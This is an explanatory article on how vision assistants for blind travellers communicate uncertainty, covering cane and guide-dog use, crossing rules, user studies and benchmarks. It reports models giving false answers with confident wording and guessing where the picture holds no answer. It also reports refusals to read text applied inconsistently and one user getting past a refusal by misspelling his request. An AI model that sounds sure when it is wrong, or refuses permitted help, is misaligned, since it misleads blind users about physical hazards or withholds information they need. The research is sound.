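# How vision assistants should communicate uncertainty to blind users in physically risky situations

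## What a vision assistant adds to a blind traveller's own information

A vision assistant is a system that answers questions about a blind person's camera view or warns of something in it. Most recent ones run on a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images or video together with text or speech and replies in language. Blind people use these systems to read labels, match clothes, find dropped earbuds and learn what is around them when they are out. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) cites World Health Organization figures of about 43 million blind people and another 295 million with moderate to severe vision impairment. "Blind users" here means both groups, unless a study recruited only one of them.

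If a vision assistant tells a blind traveller at the top of a staircase that the floor ahead is clear, the traveller can't look down to check and can fall and break a hip. The assistant therefore has to convey how far to trust each answer. How much it needs to convey depends on what the traveller already knows from other sources, which is usually more than a sighted designer would guess.

### Four kinds of assistant

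With the simplest vision assistants, the user takes a single photo, hears a description and can ask follow-up questions. The best-studied example is Be My AI, which the Be My Eyes app added in September 2023 using OpenAI's GPT-4 model. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 14 of its users (10 blind, 4 with low vision) and found that it could not give feedback in real time. The delay matters little when the user is identifying a soup tin, but on a pavement, the user and the traffic have both moved by the time the description arrives.

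Live video conversation removes some of that delay. Google released Guided Vision on 1 October 2026 inside Gemini Live, the spoken-conversation mode of its Gemini app. The user shares the phone's camera, talks, and hears descriptions as the view changes. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Gemini asks the user to pan right, tilt down or step back if the shot is poor. Google's help page, *Talk naturally with Gemini Live*, describes audio cues for "reading a small label or understanding what's around you". Keverenge tells readers not to rely on the feature for navigation or obstacle detection, or in place of a white cane, and Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026) notes that Google itself rules it out as a navigation aid. That limit is hard to keep to in practice, because Google's suggested tasks include overviews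 of unfamiliar rooms, and a person who asks for a room's layout is quite likely about to walk across it.

A continuous obstacle warner monitors the path and, without being asked, beeps, vibrates or speaks when something is in the way. Older devices measure distance with ultrasound or infrared, so they can signal that something is 80 cm ahead but can't identify it. Newer ones add cameras and object-recognition software. Apple has built a narrow version into the iPhone's Magnifier app, which uses a depth sensor on some models to signal the distance to people and doors. Most of the research systems never reach a user. Belli and colleagues, cited by Zandi and colleagues, reviewed 75 systems and found none in the top three levels of the nine-level scale engineers use to rate a technology's readiness. Only 39% of the projects had involved blind or low-vision people in the first design phase.

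The fourth kind is a human interpreter, a sighted volunteer or professional who describes the user's camera view over a live call. Be My Eyes connects callers with untrained volunteers, while the company Aira connects them with trained professionals, who have their own rules for street crossings. Some services combine human and AI interpreters. In *Introducing Project Astra*, Aira invites people to test an AI interpreter, built with Google, while human interpreters supervise for safety. Aira also helped Google develop Guided Vision. According to Digital Matters, Aira interpreted data for tens of thousands of hours, and more than 1,000 of its testers tried the model.

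### What the traveller knows without a camera

A blind person who travels alone has usually had some orientation and mobility (O&M) training, in which professionals teach blind people to travel with a cane, a guide dog and their hearing. A cane needs no battery, and it lets the traveller feel an obstacle, a change in ground texture or a drop in level as soon as the tip reaches it, without having to interpret anything.

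A guide dog scans the path, picks an open route around people and parked bicycles, and stops at kerbs. The handler chooses the destination and, because the dog doesn't read traffic signals, decides when to cross. Guide dogs are scarce because they are expensive to breed, raise and train. One large school puts the cost at about US$60,000 per dog, which the school pays rather than the handler.

Hearing covers the widest area of the three, because it also works behind the traveller and around corners, where a forward-facing camera can't see. The sound of traffic moving parallel to the traveller gives them a line to walk along. When that traffic surges forward at a junction, a trained listener infers that the signal has changed. Echoes also help, because a wall, an open doorway and a gap between buildings sound different.

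Each of these has gaps, and the gaps are where a camera could earn its place:

- **Head height.** The cane samples the ground, so a low sign, a hanging barrier or any other object that juts out above the sweep goes undetected until the traveller walks into it.
- **Signal colour.** Where a crossing has no audible signal, the traveller infers the light from the traffic. On an empty street there is no traffic to infer it from.
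- **A distant drop.** The cane finds a platform edge or a staircase a step or so before the foot does. That is enough to stop, but too late to plan a route around it.
- **A quiet vehicle.** An electric car at low speed, or a bicycle, may make too little noise to stand out on a busy street.

Zandi and colleagues also list written signs, building entrances, and a new route when construction blocks the old one. Neither a cane nor a dog can provide any of these.

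An assistant that fills these gaps by voice occupies the traveller's hearing, which a cane or guide dog leaves free. The same survey cites earlier reviews in which a stream of audio and vibration alerts overloaded travellers' remaining senses and measurably impaired their navigation. This applies to expressions of doubt as much as to descriptions, because a long caution at a kerb takes up seconds in which the traveller would have been listening for a car.

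An assistant's message is one input to a decision that the traveller makes. If the assistant reports open floor and the cane tip drops into space, the traveller goes by the cane. If the assistant reports stairs five metres ahead and the cane finds level ground, the two don't conflict, because the cane doesn't reach that far. The sensible response is to slow down and keep sweeping. Weighing inputs this way comes naturally to people who already do it with a guide dog. In a video study described by Zandi and colleagues, Due compared blind pedestrians led by a guide dog with others led by a remotely operated robot dog. In both cases, the traveller and the guide worked out the route together.

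The wording of a message affects how easily blind travellers can weigh it against their own information. An observation reports what is visible, such as "the signal shows a red hand" or "steps going down, ahead on the left", and the user can consider it together with the sound of the traffic. A verdict, such as "you can cross" or "the way is clear", tells the user what to do or whether it is safe, so the assistant has already made the judgement for them, using only the camera's view.

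### The vocabulary, on one flight of stairs

Some terms from statistics and automation research recur in discussions of how a vision assistant should express doubt. A single example can explain them. A blind woman stands in an unfamiliar station, a few steps from the top of a staircase, with her phone camera pointing ahead.

| Term | Meaning, in the station |
|---|---|
| Confidence | The probability the system assigns to its own answer being right: "stairs going down", 90%. |
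| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and actual accuracy: of a hundred reports of stairs at 90%, about ninety should be correct. |
| Threshold | The confidence above which the system gives an answer or an alert: at a threshold of 80%, it announces stairs it rates at 90% and keeps quiet about stairs it rates at 60%. |
| Abstention | The system declines to answer because the evidence is too weak: the picture shows glare and half a handrail. |
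| Policy refusal | The system declines because a rule forbids the subject, however sharp the picture: it takes no questions about whether stairs are safe. |
| Miss | The stairs are there and the system does not report them. |
| False alarm | The system reports stairs where there is only a dark stripe on a flat floor. |
| Overreliance | The woman follows the assistant when it is wrong: she hears "clear floor" and stops sweeping her cane. |
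| Underreliance | She ignores the assistant when it is right, perhaps because it cried "stairs" at every stripe that morning. |

An assistant that abstains because it is uncertain can sound the same as one that refuses because of a policy. A better photo may resolve an abstention but never a refusal, so a user who can't tell which she has heard may stand at the top of the stairs taking more pictures when none will help. Silence from a warning device is worse, because it may mean either that the floor is flat or that the device's confidence in a hazard fell just short of its warning threshold.

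### Noticing an error without sight

A sighted person who reads "clear floor" while looking at a staircase immediately dismisses the message. A blind user has to notice the mistake some other way, and the message itself seldom helps. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026), an interview study of 19 blind and low-vision people in the United States, concludes that these tools can deliver an error with the same confidence as a correct answer. A relative who misreads a label, by contrast, may hesitate or admit that the print is small. Participants found checking easiest when they already knew something about the subject. One used their own expertise to catch a wrong measurement that the system had given with no hint of doubt. The paper infers that users are least able to judge an answer where they most need one. This could happen in an unfamiliar station, for example.

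Users still check an assistant's descriptions, and with some ingenuity. The fullest account is *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 blind screen reader users in 2024. Participants had a settled scepticism towards both AI and human helpers, and one said she would not "hang a life on" an AI description. Models have improved since then, so the particular errors in the study may be out of date, but users probably still have the same habits of checking.

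Users first check a vision assistant's description against their own senses and memory. One of Tang's participants was about to microwave what the app Seeing AI had identified as a hot pie when he checked and found that it was a packet of macaroni and cheese. Xie and colleagues found that when Be My AI described objects that weren't there, users compared the description with their spatial memory and what they could hear. This is the best check available during travel, because the traveller is already using a cane and listening. But it fails for the things the traveller wanted a camera for, such as the colour of a signal, which nobody can feel.

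A traveller can check an answer by taking more photos. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes the answer "bottle" if it comes back three times. This works well against blur and bad framing, but less well against a fault in the model. If the model misread one picture in ten and its errors were independent, it would misread three in a row only once in a thousand times. But a model that mistakes a stair edge for a painted stripe will probably do so again from half a metre to the left, in which case the chance of three wrong answers is much closer to one in ten.

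Tang's blind co-author had a similar problem at home with a radiator panel. He switched its buttons on and off and kept rewording his questions to see whether Be My AI would register the changes and answer consistently. He learned only by asking his partner that the app had been supplying details that didn't match the panel, such as a green power button that was actually unlit.

A second source guards better against repeated errors, provided it fails in different ways from the first. One of Sakib's interviewees scans a barcode and then checks whether the AI's description agrees. Others compare two apps or two models, but this is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because two apps may run on the same model. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) also reports cross-checking among blind users, as well as a slower method, in which they try a tool where a mistake would do little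 harm to learn what it gets wrong. This gives them a useful sense of the tool's limits at home, but it is doubtful how far that knowledge applies on a railway platform, and a model update can suddenly make it out of date.

Blind users turn to a sighted person as a last resort. When the AI "is acting weird" about money or a document, one of Sakib's participants gives up on it and calls a volunteer. Dey and colleagues' interviewees preferred a human for financial and medical matters and for information critical to navigation. Dey and colleagues argue that this strategy works only if users can tell beforehand which questions will matter. A user may ask "What's in front of me?" out of idle curiosity and get an answer that leaves out a staircase.

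All of these checks take time, and most need a free hand and a user who is standing still, so they suit a kitchen table far better than a kerb. Users also start them only once they suspect something. In interviews by Sakib and colleagues, participants often blamed themselves when a low-stakes answer was wrong, saying that the light was bad or that they had held the camera too close. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one said. The researchers call this a self-blame bias and argue that it shields the model from scrutiny, because the user assumes the software works and only the picture was at fault.

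The evidence for this is thin. The researchers interviewed six people and did not check the photos to see whether the camera work or the model had caused each error. Users will sometimes have been right to blame their photos, since bad pictures do produce bad answers. Not everyone blamed their photos, though; another participant complained that the AI makes things up "just to give me an answer". The study by Dey and colleagues adds little independent evidence, as it comes from the same research group in San Antonio and recruited mainly through the same organisation, the National Federation of the Blind.

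Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it would matter on a staircase. A user who blames every error on her own aim will aim more carefully next time and then trust the result more, even when the picture was fine and the model was wrong. Sakib and colleagues want assistants to flag poor input explicitly, so that users can tell a bad photo from a bad prediction. Spoken aiming cues like those in Guided Vision partly do this, but they could also reinforce users' self-blame if the assistant never mentions any fault except how they hold the phone.

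## Deciding which travel questions an assistant should answer

A designer has to decide which questions an assistant should answer before choosing how it should express doubt. The same model will answer "Where is the door?" and "Can I cross now?" from a camera view in the same tone. But the questions differ in how serious the consequences of a wrong answer are, how soon harm follows, and whether the user can catch the mistake first. A designer who sorts travel situations by these criteria can let the assistant answer some questions freely, limit it to describing the scene for others, and have it decline a few.

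### What a wrong answer costs

An assistant can miss a hazard or report one that isn't there, and these mistakes are rarely equally harmful. *What to Distinguish and How?* (2026) asked people with low vision about a system that highlights important objects in their view. They regarded missed objects as a safety problem because they would walk on unaware of the hazard. False detections mostly confused them, though some helped. One participant noticed and avoided a bike rack because the system had highlighted it as a fence.

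*NavSight in the Wild* (2026), a study of low-vision people using a similar app outdoors, also found that attitudes to errors depended on the consequences. Five participants said that false detections occasionally helped by alerting them to possible hazards. But in one case the app's highlight for the pavement extended over a step, hiding the change in height. A usual measure of accuracy would treat this as a slightly misplaced boundary, but it could falsely reassure a walker that the ground was level. Participants in both studies could use some sight to check the app, so a blind user would probably find false detections less useful and hidden steps more dangerous.

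Blind users' tolerance of errors also varies. *Not All Errors are Created Equal* (2016) surveyed 41 blind people online about three types of error that indoor navigation aids make, and found some more acceptable than others. *Embracing Errors* (Abdolrahmani, Easley and colleagues, 2017) then examined how the context of use affects that acceptance. Designers can use this kind of research to learn which errors will make people give up on a device. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the survey respondents were predicting their own reactions, and people can forgive an error that would hurt them.

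How quickly a mistake could cause harm matters because the user needs time to check the assistant's answer. If the assistant directs her to the wrong door, she finds out when she touches the wall. If it misses a staircase, she may step onto the stairs before she can check. The way she can check also depends on the hazard, since a cane can detect the edge of a stair but not a red light.

| Situation | Cost of wrong reassurance | Cost of wrong caution | Time to harm | What the user can check with | Suitable answer |
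|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a door | A walk to a wall or the wrong entrance | Passing the door and asking again | Minutes, usually without injury | Hand, cane, the sound of people going in | Direction, distance, position of the handle |
| Obstacle on the pavement | A collision, often worst at head height | A needless detour, and less attention to the next warning | A second or two | Cane, for anything near the ground | The object, its height and its side |
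| Stairs down | A fall | A few seconds of slower walking | One step | Cane, if the user is still sweeping it | Report stairs; never promise that there are none |
| Platform edge | A fall onto the track | A pause, or a step back towards another edge | One step | Cane, and textured paving where it exists | Report the edge and its side; never promise a clear path |
| Pedestrian signal | Stepping out in front of traffic | Waiting for the next cycle | Seconds | The surge of parallel traffic, if there is any | The symbol, and whether it has just changed |
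| Gap in traffic | A vehicle hits the user | A longer wait or a longer route | Seconds, with no safe place to stop halfway | Hearing, where vehicles are audible early enough | Describe the crossing; decline to judge the gap |

The last column is a judgement based on the others, and a designer should test it with blind travellers. Mistaken caution usually does less harm than mistaken reassurance, but the platform is a partial exception. On an island platform, which has tracks on both sides, a user who backs away from a wrongly reported edge moves towards a real one. A warning there has to include which side the edge is on.

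The user's purpose can also change which row applies. Someone who asks "Where are the stairs?" may be looking for the way down, in which case a false report only sends her on a short, unnecessary walk, while a correct one leads her to a drop. The assistant should treat the stairs as both a destination and a hazard in the same answer.

Questions about finding a door are the easy case. Aira lists "the last 50 feet" among the main uses of its human interpreters. When a user gets out of a car and can't tell where the entrance is, the interpreter describes the layout, the angle to walk at and the location of the door handle. If an AI assistant gets this wrong, it wastes the user's time, but she can soon correct the mistake by touch.

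### Observation or verdict at the kerb

Aira's rule for street crossings is much narrower. Before the user decides to cross, the interpreter can describe the number of lanes, whether the crossing runs straight or at a slant, and any obstacles at either kerb. Aira tells users that its interpreters can't predict when it is safe to cross. Once the user steps into the road, the interpreter stays silent by default, but the user can ask for basic information, such as whether she is veering, what is in her path and how far away the opposite kerb is.

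Guide Dogs NSW/ACT's *Be My Eyes Safety Guidelines* (2026) are stricter. The Australian organisation's orientation and mobility specialists take calls through the Be My Eyes app, but they won't talk with a caller who is crossing a road, using stairs, or getting on or off public transport, because this could distract the caller. They offer visual information that may help a caller decide, but they don't take part in the decision.

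These are sighted people, and the Australian ones teach blind people to travel for a living, but they still won't tell a caller when to cross. This is probably partly because an interpreter sees only what the phone points at, and a car approaching from the side may be out of view. An AI model working from the same video has the same limitation. The interpreter's silence also works because the user knows about it beforehand and doesn't mistake it for an all-clear. An AI assistant that copied Aira's rule would have to tell the user that it was going to be silent before they stepped off the kerb.

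At a crossing with a signal, "the signal shows a walking figure" is an observation and "you can cross" is a verdict. The verdict also implies that no driver is turning across the user's path, no cyclist is running the light, and enough of the walking phase remains for the user to cross at her own pace. The camera may have no evidence about any of these.

An observation can also leave out something the user needs. *Individuals with severely impaired vision can learn useful orientation and mobility skills*, a study that taught crossing skills in virtual streets, explains that engineers time signals so that a pedestrian who leaves the kerb within a set period after the WALK sign comes on will have enough time to finish crossing. A user who hears only "walk" doesn't know whether the sign came on one second ago or ten. "The signal has just changed to walk" is a much better message, but the assistant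 can give it only if the camera was on the signal when it changed. Otherwise, the assistant should say that it doesn't know when the signal changed, so that the user can wait for the next cycle.

An assistant can convey an observation without words. In *A New Accessible Pedestrian Signal for Blind Travelers*, the deafblind lawyer Haben Girma demonstrates an iPhone app called OKO at a street corner. The phone beeps and pulses slowly while the signal is red, and faster when it turns green. She puts the phone in her pocket, tells her guide dog "Forward!", and they cross. She welcomes the app and also asks how reliable it is.

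Her question shows a weakness in the distinction between observation and verdict. A blind traveller can check a fast beep against the surge of parallel traffic. One respondent in *Experience of Multisensory Environments in Public Space among People with Visual Impairment* depends on that surge and therefore considers hybrid vehicles very dangerous. When the street is empty or the cars are quiet, the beep may be the traveller's only evidence, and a wrong observation then sends her into the road just as a wrong verdict would. Keeping to observations protects users who can check them against other evidence, but it does little for others unless the observations are very accurate.

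One argument for verdicts is that "Stop" is quicker to hear and act on than a description, and an assistant could give verdicts only in the cautious direction. Guide Pup, a small guidance app, can return STOP when the scene is unclear, when its confidence is low or when it has detected a hazard. Its safety page tells users to pause and reorient the phone, and not to treat the output as proof that the path is safe. On a pavement, a false STOP only delays the user by a few seconds, so erring towards caution makes sense. In the middle of a road, stopping is itself dangerous. STOP can also mean either that the app is unsure or that it has detected a hazard, so the user can't tell a smeared lens from a hole in the ground. And after a week of hearing STOP at real hazards, she may start to treat its absence as permission to walk.

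### How blind travellers judge a gap in traffic

Where no signal or stop sign controls the traffic, the traveller has to find a gap herself. The old advice was to cross when the street was quiet. *Teaching students to recognize and deal with Situations of Uncertainty* (Troisi and Sauerburger, 2022) explains why O&M instructors should no longer rely on it. Suppose a traveller needs 7 seconds to cross and can't hear cars until they are less than 7 seconds away. The street can sound quiet when a car is close enough to reach her before she finishes crossing. Troisi and Sauerburger call this a Situation of Uncertainty. If she can hear every approaching vehicle early enough to finish crossing before it arrives, she is in a Situation of Confidence.

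Nobody can tell by looking at a road whether a blind pedestrian will hear cars early enough to cross. In *Situations of Uncertainty*, a page from Sauerburger's online self-study guide, an instructor recalls choosing a crossing that she was sure would give her client plenty of warning. The road had two lanes, slow and light traffic, and nothing to block the sound. The client listened and said she couldn't hear the cars well enough. The instructor could see them coming, but neither woman could hear them until they were about 5 seconds away.

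Students therefore learn to compare their crossing time with the warning time they get from hearing an approaching vehicle. The instructor first times the student's crossing. The student then imagines crossing and reports when she would have reached the other side, repeating this until her estimate is accurate to within about a second. Most people learn this in five to ten minutes. Next, she stands at the kerb, waits for quiet, and reports the first sound that might be a vehicle. The instructor measures the warning time, from her report until the vehicle passes, and the student guesses whether it was longer than her crossing time.

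After enough vehicles have gone by, she applies a flowchart to each direction of traffic separately. She is in a Situation of Uncertainty if any warning time was shorter than her crossing time for that part of the street, or close to it, or if the warning times varied widely. Troisi and Sauerburger consider 12 to 25 seconds a wide range and 12 to 15 seconds a narrow one. Both directions have to pass this test. If too few vehicles came by to judge, or the street never became quiet, the crossing counts as uncertain.

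In one lesson, a woman took 10 seconds to cross on her first attempt and 13 on her second, so the instructor used 13 as her crossing time. A car she heard in quiet conditions arrived after 7 seconds, when she would have been about halfway across. In another lesson, a man who needed 7 seconds to cross heard cars 21 and 22 seconds before they arrived, and concluded that he could cross whenever it was quiet. Both students' first reports of cars didn't count because earlier cars were still driving away, and the sound of a receding car can mask that of an approaching one.

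Instructors encourage false alarms in this exercise. If a student reports a possible car and none comes, the instructor praises the report. Without that praise, Troisi and Sauerburger warn, the student may wait next time until she is more certain, which shortens her warning time.

A student who recognises uncertainty may still decide to cross. She considers who has the right of way, how likely an undetected vehicle is to reach her, how likely it is to hit her, and how badly she would be hurt. The severity of injury depends heavily on the vehicle's speed. The article gives about a 20% chance of serious injury or death below 32 km/h, and 70% above 73 km/h. The woman with the 13-second crossing put her own figure at 42%, decided that the risk was unacceptable, and looked at alternatives with her instructor. A traveller can get help, cross somewhere else, take a ride or put off the trip.

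An assessment of a crossing holds only for the time it was made. In 2010 a blind man and his guide dog were killed at a crossing outside Philadelphia. The city had installed an accessible signal a few blocks away at his request. Instructors who analysed the crossing where he died a few weeks later found a Situation of Uncertainty on a Friday afternoon and a Situation of Confidence on a Saturday evening.

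An AI assistant that offered to find gaps in traffic would have to pass the same test as the student's hearing. A car at 50 km/h covers about 180 metres in 13 seconds, so for the woman in the first lesson, the assistant would have to detect every car at that distance, in both directions, with a phone camera that faces one way. Until someone has measured its warning times, "no cars visible" may mean that the road is empty or that the assistant hasn't yet detected a car. The assistant could still help by counting the lanes, pointing out a parked van that blocks the sound, or finding a signal further down the street.

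### Asking a model whether it is safe

In *Is it safe to cross?*, Hwang, Kwon and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4V directly how safe it was to cross the street in 55 images from a four-legged robot's cameras. One researcher steered the robot while another drove a car to stage dangerous scenes. Three researchers rated each image on five levels, from "totally unsafe" to "totally safe", using written rules about approaching cars, the traffic light, the pedestrian signal and other people on the crossing.

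GPT-4V matched the researchers' safety rating on 25% of the plain images, when random guessing among five levels would give 20%. Instructions to reason step by step reduced this to 16%. The answers became longer, and the model tended to treat even a distant car as a danger. Accuracy rose to 45% when the researchers coloured in the outlines of objects, and also when they added arrows showing movement. The gain from the outlines is weaker evidence of better judgment, because they made the model rate more scenes as unsafe and most of the scenes were unsafe. The arrows also improved the match between the model's ranking of scenes and the researchers' ranking. Arrows can show whether a car is approaching or parked, which a still image doesn't.

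GPT-4V is long out of date, so these percentages don't describe current models, but the way the test defined safety is still a useful warning. The rules put "no moving car" and "moving car not visible" in the same category, so a scene could count as totally safe while a car approached from outside the picture. O&M instructors teach their students not to infer that no car is coming because they can't detect one. The accuracy figure also treated all mistakes alike, whether the model rated a safe crossing slightly too low or rated a deadly one as safe. Even with written rules, agreement among the three raters was substantial but far from complete. People would agree much more easily on whether a signal showed a red hand, so an assistant's observations are easier to test than its judgments about safety.

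*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that uses 761 videos, 530 from blind and low-vision people and the rest staged. In one task, a model must alert the user, without being asked, when something important for navigation appears. The score combines the alert's timing with the correctness of its content. On pedestrian lights, GPT-5 scored 8.7 out of 100, GPT-4o 13.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 28.7. The same models scored between 57 and 63 when they answered users' questions about a wide range of things in the videos.

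Those models also have newer versions. A low score may reflect a late alert as much as a misread light, so the figures aren't error rates for reading signals. But they suggest that a model that answers questions fairly well may still be poor at choosing when to speak.

### Warnings that cover everything

Many companies issue one broad warning instead of sorting questions by risk. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) records that Be My Eyes warned its users not to rely on Be My AI for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. The warning was justified, because testers had found that the model could make basic errors, sometimes with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence". It had told one tester about an item that wasn't on the menu.

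Be My Eyes' current *Terms of Service* (2026) go further and tell users, "Do not use Be My Eyes to cross the street". They apply this to volunteers as well as AI because a crossing involves too many variables. They also rule out using the service as a mobility aid or for "any critical purpose that could affect your health or safety". Read literally, these restrictions cover most questions a blind person might ask while walking.

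Another clause forbids relying on Be My AI as the "sole decision source" for actions that may cause harm, which seems to allow using it as one source among several. The company then urges users who ignore the prohibitions to have a human review the AI's results before acting. This is sensible advice for reading a list of ingredients, but it doesn't help at a crossing, where users aren't allowed to rely on the app's volunteers either. Users also agree to release the company from liability for harm resulting from the AI's output.

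A warning also has to reach the user. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, studied six blind and two low-vision people using the video mode that OpenAI had released in December 2024. When a user opened the mode, it briefly displayed a notice against using it for live navigation or decisions "that may impact your health or safety". Screen readers couldn't read the notice, so blind users, who were far more likely than sighted users to navigate with the feature, got no warning.

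A notice at start-up, even an accessible one, comes too early. The user has probably forgotten it by the time she reaches the kerb, and it gives the same warning for a door as for a platform edge. It would be more useful for the assistant to state the limits that apply to each question when she asks it. If she asks whether she can cross, for example, it would report the signal and add that it can't judge the traffic.

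### The charge of paternalism

Blind users have objected to protective limits on these systems. During the Be My AI trial, testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of people's faces, which OpenAI had restricted over privacy and bias concerns. OpenAI acknowledged that sighted people get this information just by being in a public place, and began working on ways to describe faces without naming people. The same argument applies to pedestrian signals, which sighted people check before deciding for themselves whether to cross. If an assistant refuses to read the signal, a blind person may still have to cross, but with less information.

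The O&M profession also treats the decision as the traveller's own. Sauerburger and Wall Emerson (2022) set informed decisions as the aim of instruction in *Teaching Street Crossing at Streets and Lanes*, a position paper that the profession's American association approved. Troisi and Sauerburger accept that students will differ in how much risk they tolerate. A refusal can also feel dismissive. When ChatGPT told one of Chang's participants that she might have to check a sign or ask someone nearby, she asked whether that might make a blind person feel dismissed.

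Other participants in the same study supported the case for limits. One would rather have "no information at all than misleading information", and another said she would always put her safety above convenience. Eight people are too few to represent blind travellers in general, but their caution fits the way O&M instructors teach risk. The woman with the 13-second crossing could make an informed choice because she had measured her crossing time and heard how late the cars became audible. A user whose assistant has an unknown error rate has no equivalent figures, so she can't make an informed choice even if the decision is left to her.

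The objection is therefore strong against an assistant that refuses to read a signal it can read reliably, but much weaker against one that declines to pick a gap in traffic, which trained human interpreters also decline to do. A signal reader whose reliability nobody has published falls between these two cases. Its maker could answer Girma's question by measuring how often it reports "walk" when the signal shows a red hand.

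## Measuring how often the model is wrong and whether it knows

To find out how often an assistant reports "walk" when the signal shows a red hand, its maker has to test it on pictures labelled with the right answers. The maker also needs to know whether the system's confidence is lower on the pictures it gets wrong. A system that gets one answer in five wrong but marks most of those errors as doubtful may serve a blind traveller better than one that gets one in ten wrong and marks none of them.

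### Why tidy test images mislead

Most tests of vision-language models use photos taken by sighted people. Anders Søgaard, a language-processing researcher at the University of Copenhagen, and his colleagues reviewed the usual tests and found clear subjects, short questions and obvious answers (Hildebrandt, 2026, *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*). A high score on such pictures shows that a model can recognise a well-framed object, but it gives developers little evidence of how the model handles a photo that shows only half a sign.

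In *EgoBlind*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared videos by blind people with videos by sighted people. In the blind people's footage the subject was often off-centre or out of focus, the camera tilted or shook, and obstructions or poor light hid part of the scene. The clips came from people who publish videos for an audience, so an ordinary user's footage may well be worse.

Public collections of blind people's photos become less useful as tests as developers train models on them. The best known, VizWiz, pairs the photos with the questions their takers asked. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on VizWiz. The two highest scores, 75.6% and 72.2%, came from models that had seen VizWiz questions in training. The best of the other models scored 65.1%.

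Developers need to test the model on new pictures and questions from blind users' everyday use, including failed shots. They should keep the blurred pictures, which are the only way to test whether the system detects blur. For video, the model should receive only the frames up to the moment of the question, as in EgoBlind, because a live assistant has no later frames.

Someone at the scene should also record what was there, because people who label the footage afterwards, like the model, can't see a step just outside the frame. Three students who watched EgoBlind's videos matched its reference answers only 87.4% of the time, though some of the mismatch probably comes from questions with several reasonable answers.

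The test also has to give the model the same instructions the product does. When Xiao and colleagues replaced a prompt written for blind users with an ordinary one, GPT-4o's accuracy on navigation questions fell from 52.6% to 46.6%.

### Two weeks of everyday questions

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest record of errors in daily use. In the study, 20 people, 13 blind and 7 with low vision, each spent two weeks between October and December 2024 using an app that ran on GPT-4o. The user took a photo, heard a one-sentence description and could ask questions about it. The app stored the photo and the conversation, and asked the user to rate the result.

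The participants made 551 entries and asked 626 questions. The researchers judged that the photos held enough evidence to answer 549. GPT-4o answered 311 of these correctly (56.6%) and another 35 correctly but incompletely (6.4%). It got 43 partly wrong and 79 wholly wrong (22.2% together). It declined to answer 59 (10.8%), and the other 22 received an irrelevant reply or none, mostly because of technical failures. Excluding the 59 it declined and these 22, 26% of its answers contained something false.

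The opening descriptions were much better. Almost 92% contained nothing invented, so a developer who tested only descriptions would have thought the model nearly faultless. Errors were more common when users asked for something specific. Of 156 requests to read text or graphics, 54 produced false information, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. Questions about where something was are the closest to what a traveller needs. Nearly a third of the answers to these were wrong, though there were only about twenty such questions.

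Participants nevertheless rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 4.13 for satisfaction. Low trust ratings typically followed errors that users had caught by acting on the answer or asking someone. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould and was told it had none, but a friend standing nearby could see the mould. Without the friend, he would have had no reason to rate the answer low. These trust ratings therefore can't replace measuring accuracy directly.

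GPT-4o's 59 refusals had little to do with uncertainty. In 28 of them, the model declined to read text, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive, and in 15 it declined to identify people or objects. By the definitions used for the staircase example, most of these were policy refusals. The model applied the policy inconsistently: it wouldn't read some participants the name or address on their post, but it read one man a whole letter about his salary. Another participant got past a restriction by misspelling his request. When text was unreadable, the model gave a confident-sounding answer instead of declining.

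A developer who counted these refusals as caution would have badly misjudged the model. A count of declined answers is useful only if it separates them by reason.

The figures don't apply directly to walking along a pavement. Two-thirds of the entries came from homes and other living spaces, and only about a tenth from transit settings. The researchers had also told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone. All the participants were experienced users of such tools, and beginners might have taken worse photos or asked vaguer questions. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with several generations of models.

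### Declining when the picture holds no answer

The diary study's percentages leave out the 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photos, which an honest assistant should decline to answer. Karamolegkou and colleagues built a test for such questions. They surveyed 106 people with visual impairments about the tasks and problems that mattered to them, then tested 13 openly available models, none larger than 11 billion parameters, on five kinds of task.

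One of these tasks used videos by blind and low-vision people and included questions that couldn't be answered from the video. In one example, the user asks what is written on a parcel. The right reply is that the video doesn't show enough to tell, but the model answered "Amazon". In the paper's first version, which covered 12 models, Karamolegkou and colleagues reported accuracies between 7.7% and 17.7% on such questions. Telling the models that they could answer "Not enough information" helped only a little.

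Søgaard told Hildebrandt that the most difficult questions get the most confident answers. The low scores are consistent with that impression, but they show only that the models guessed. Showing how sure the models appeared would require measuring their confidence. The models were also small, and larger commercial ones may behave differently.

Newer models differ from GPT-4o, the model in the diary study, and from one another. *VB* (2026) tests how well models reason about what is visible in an image. GPT-5 declined to answer 78 of 300 items, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 14. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher overall, 0.727 against 0.625, although the scoring gives partial credit for declining. GPT-4o scored 0.728. A maker can't assume that a current model has the diary study's error rate, or that a newer model has fixed the problem.

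Making a model guess can reveal whether it had good reason to decline. *JMed48k* (2026) removed the figures from questions in Japanese medical licensing exams, and GPT-5 refused to answer 260 of them. Told to guess anyway, it answered 250 and got 25% right, compared with about 20% expected by chance, so it was right to refuse because it didn't know the answers. Developers could use the same test to measure how many good answers an assistant withholds. But a missing picture is easy to notice, and a model that notices it may still overlook glare on half a handrail.

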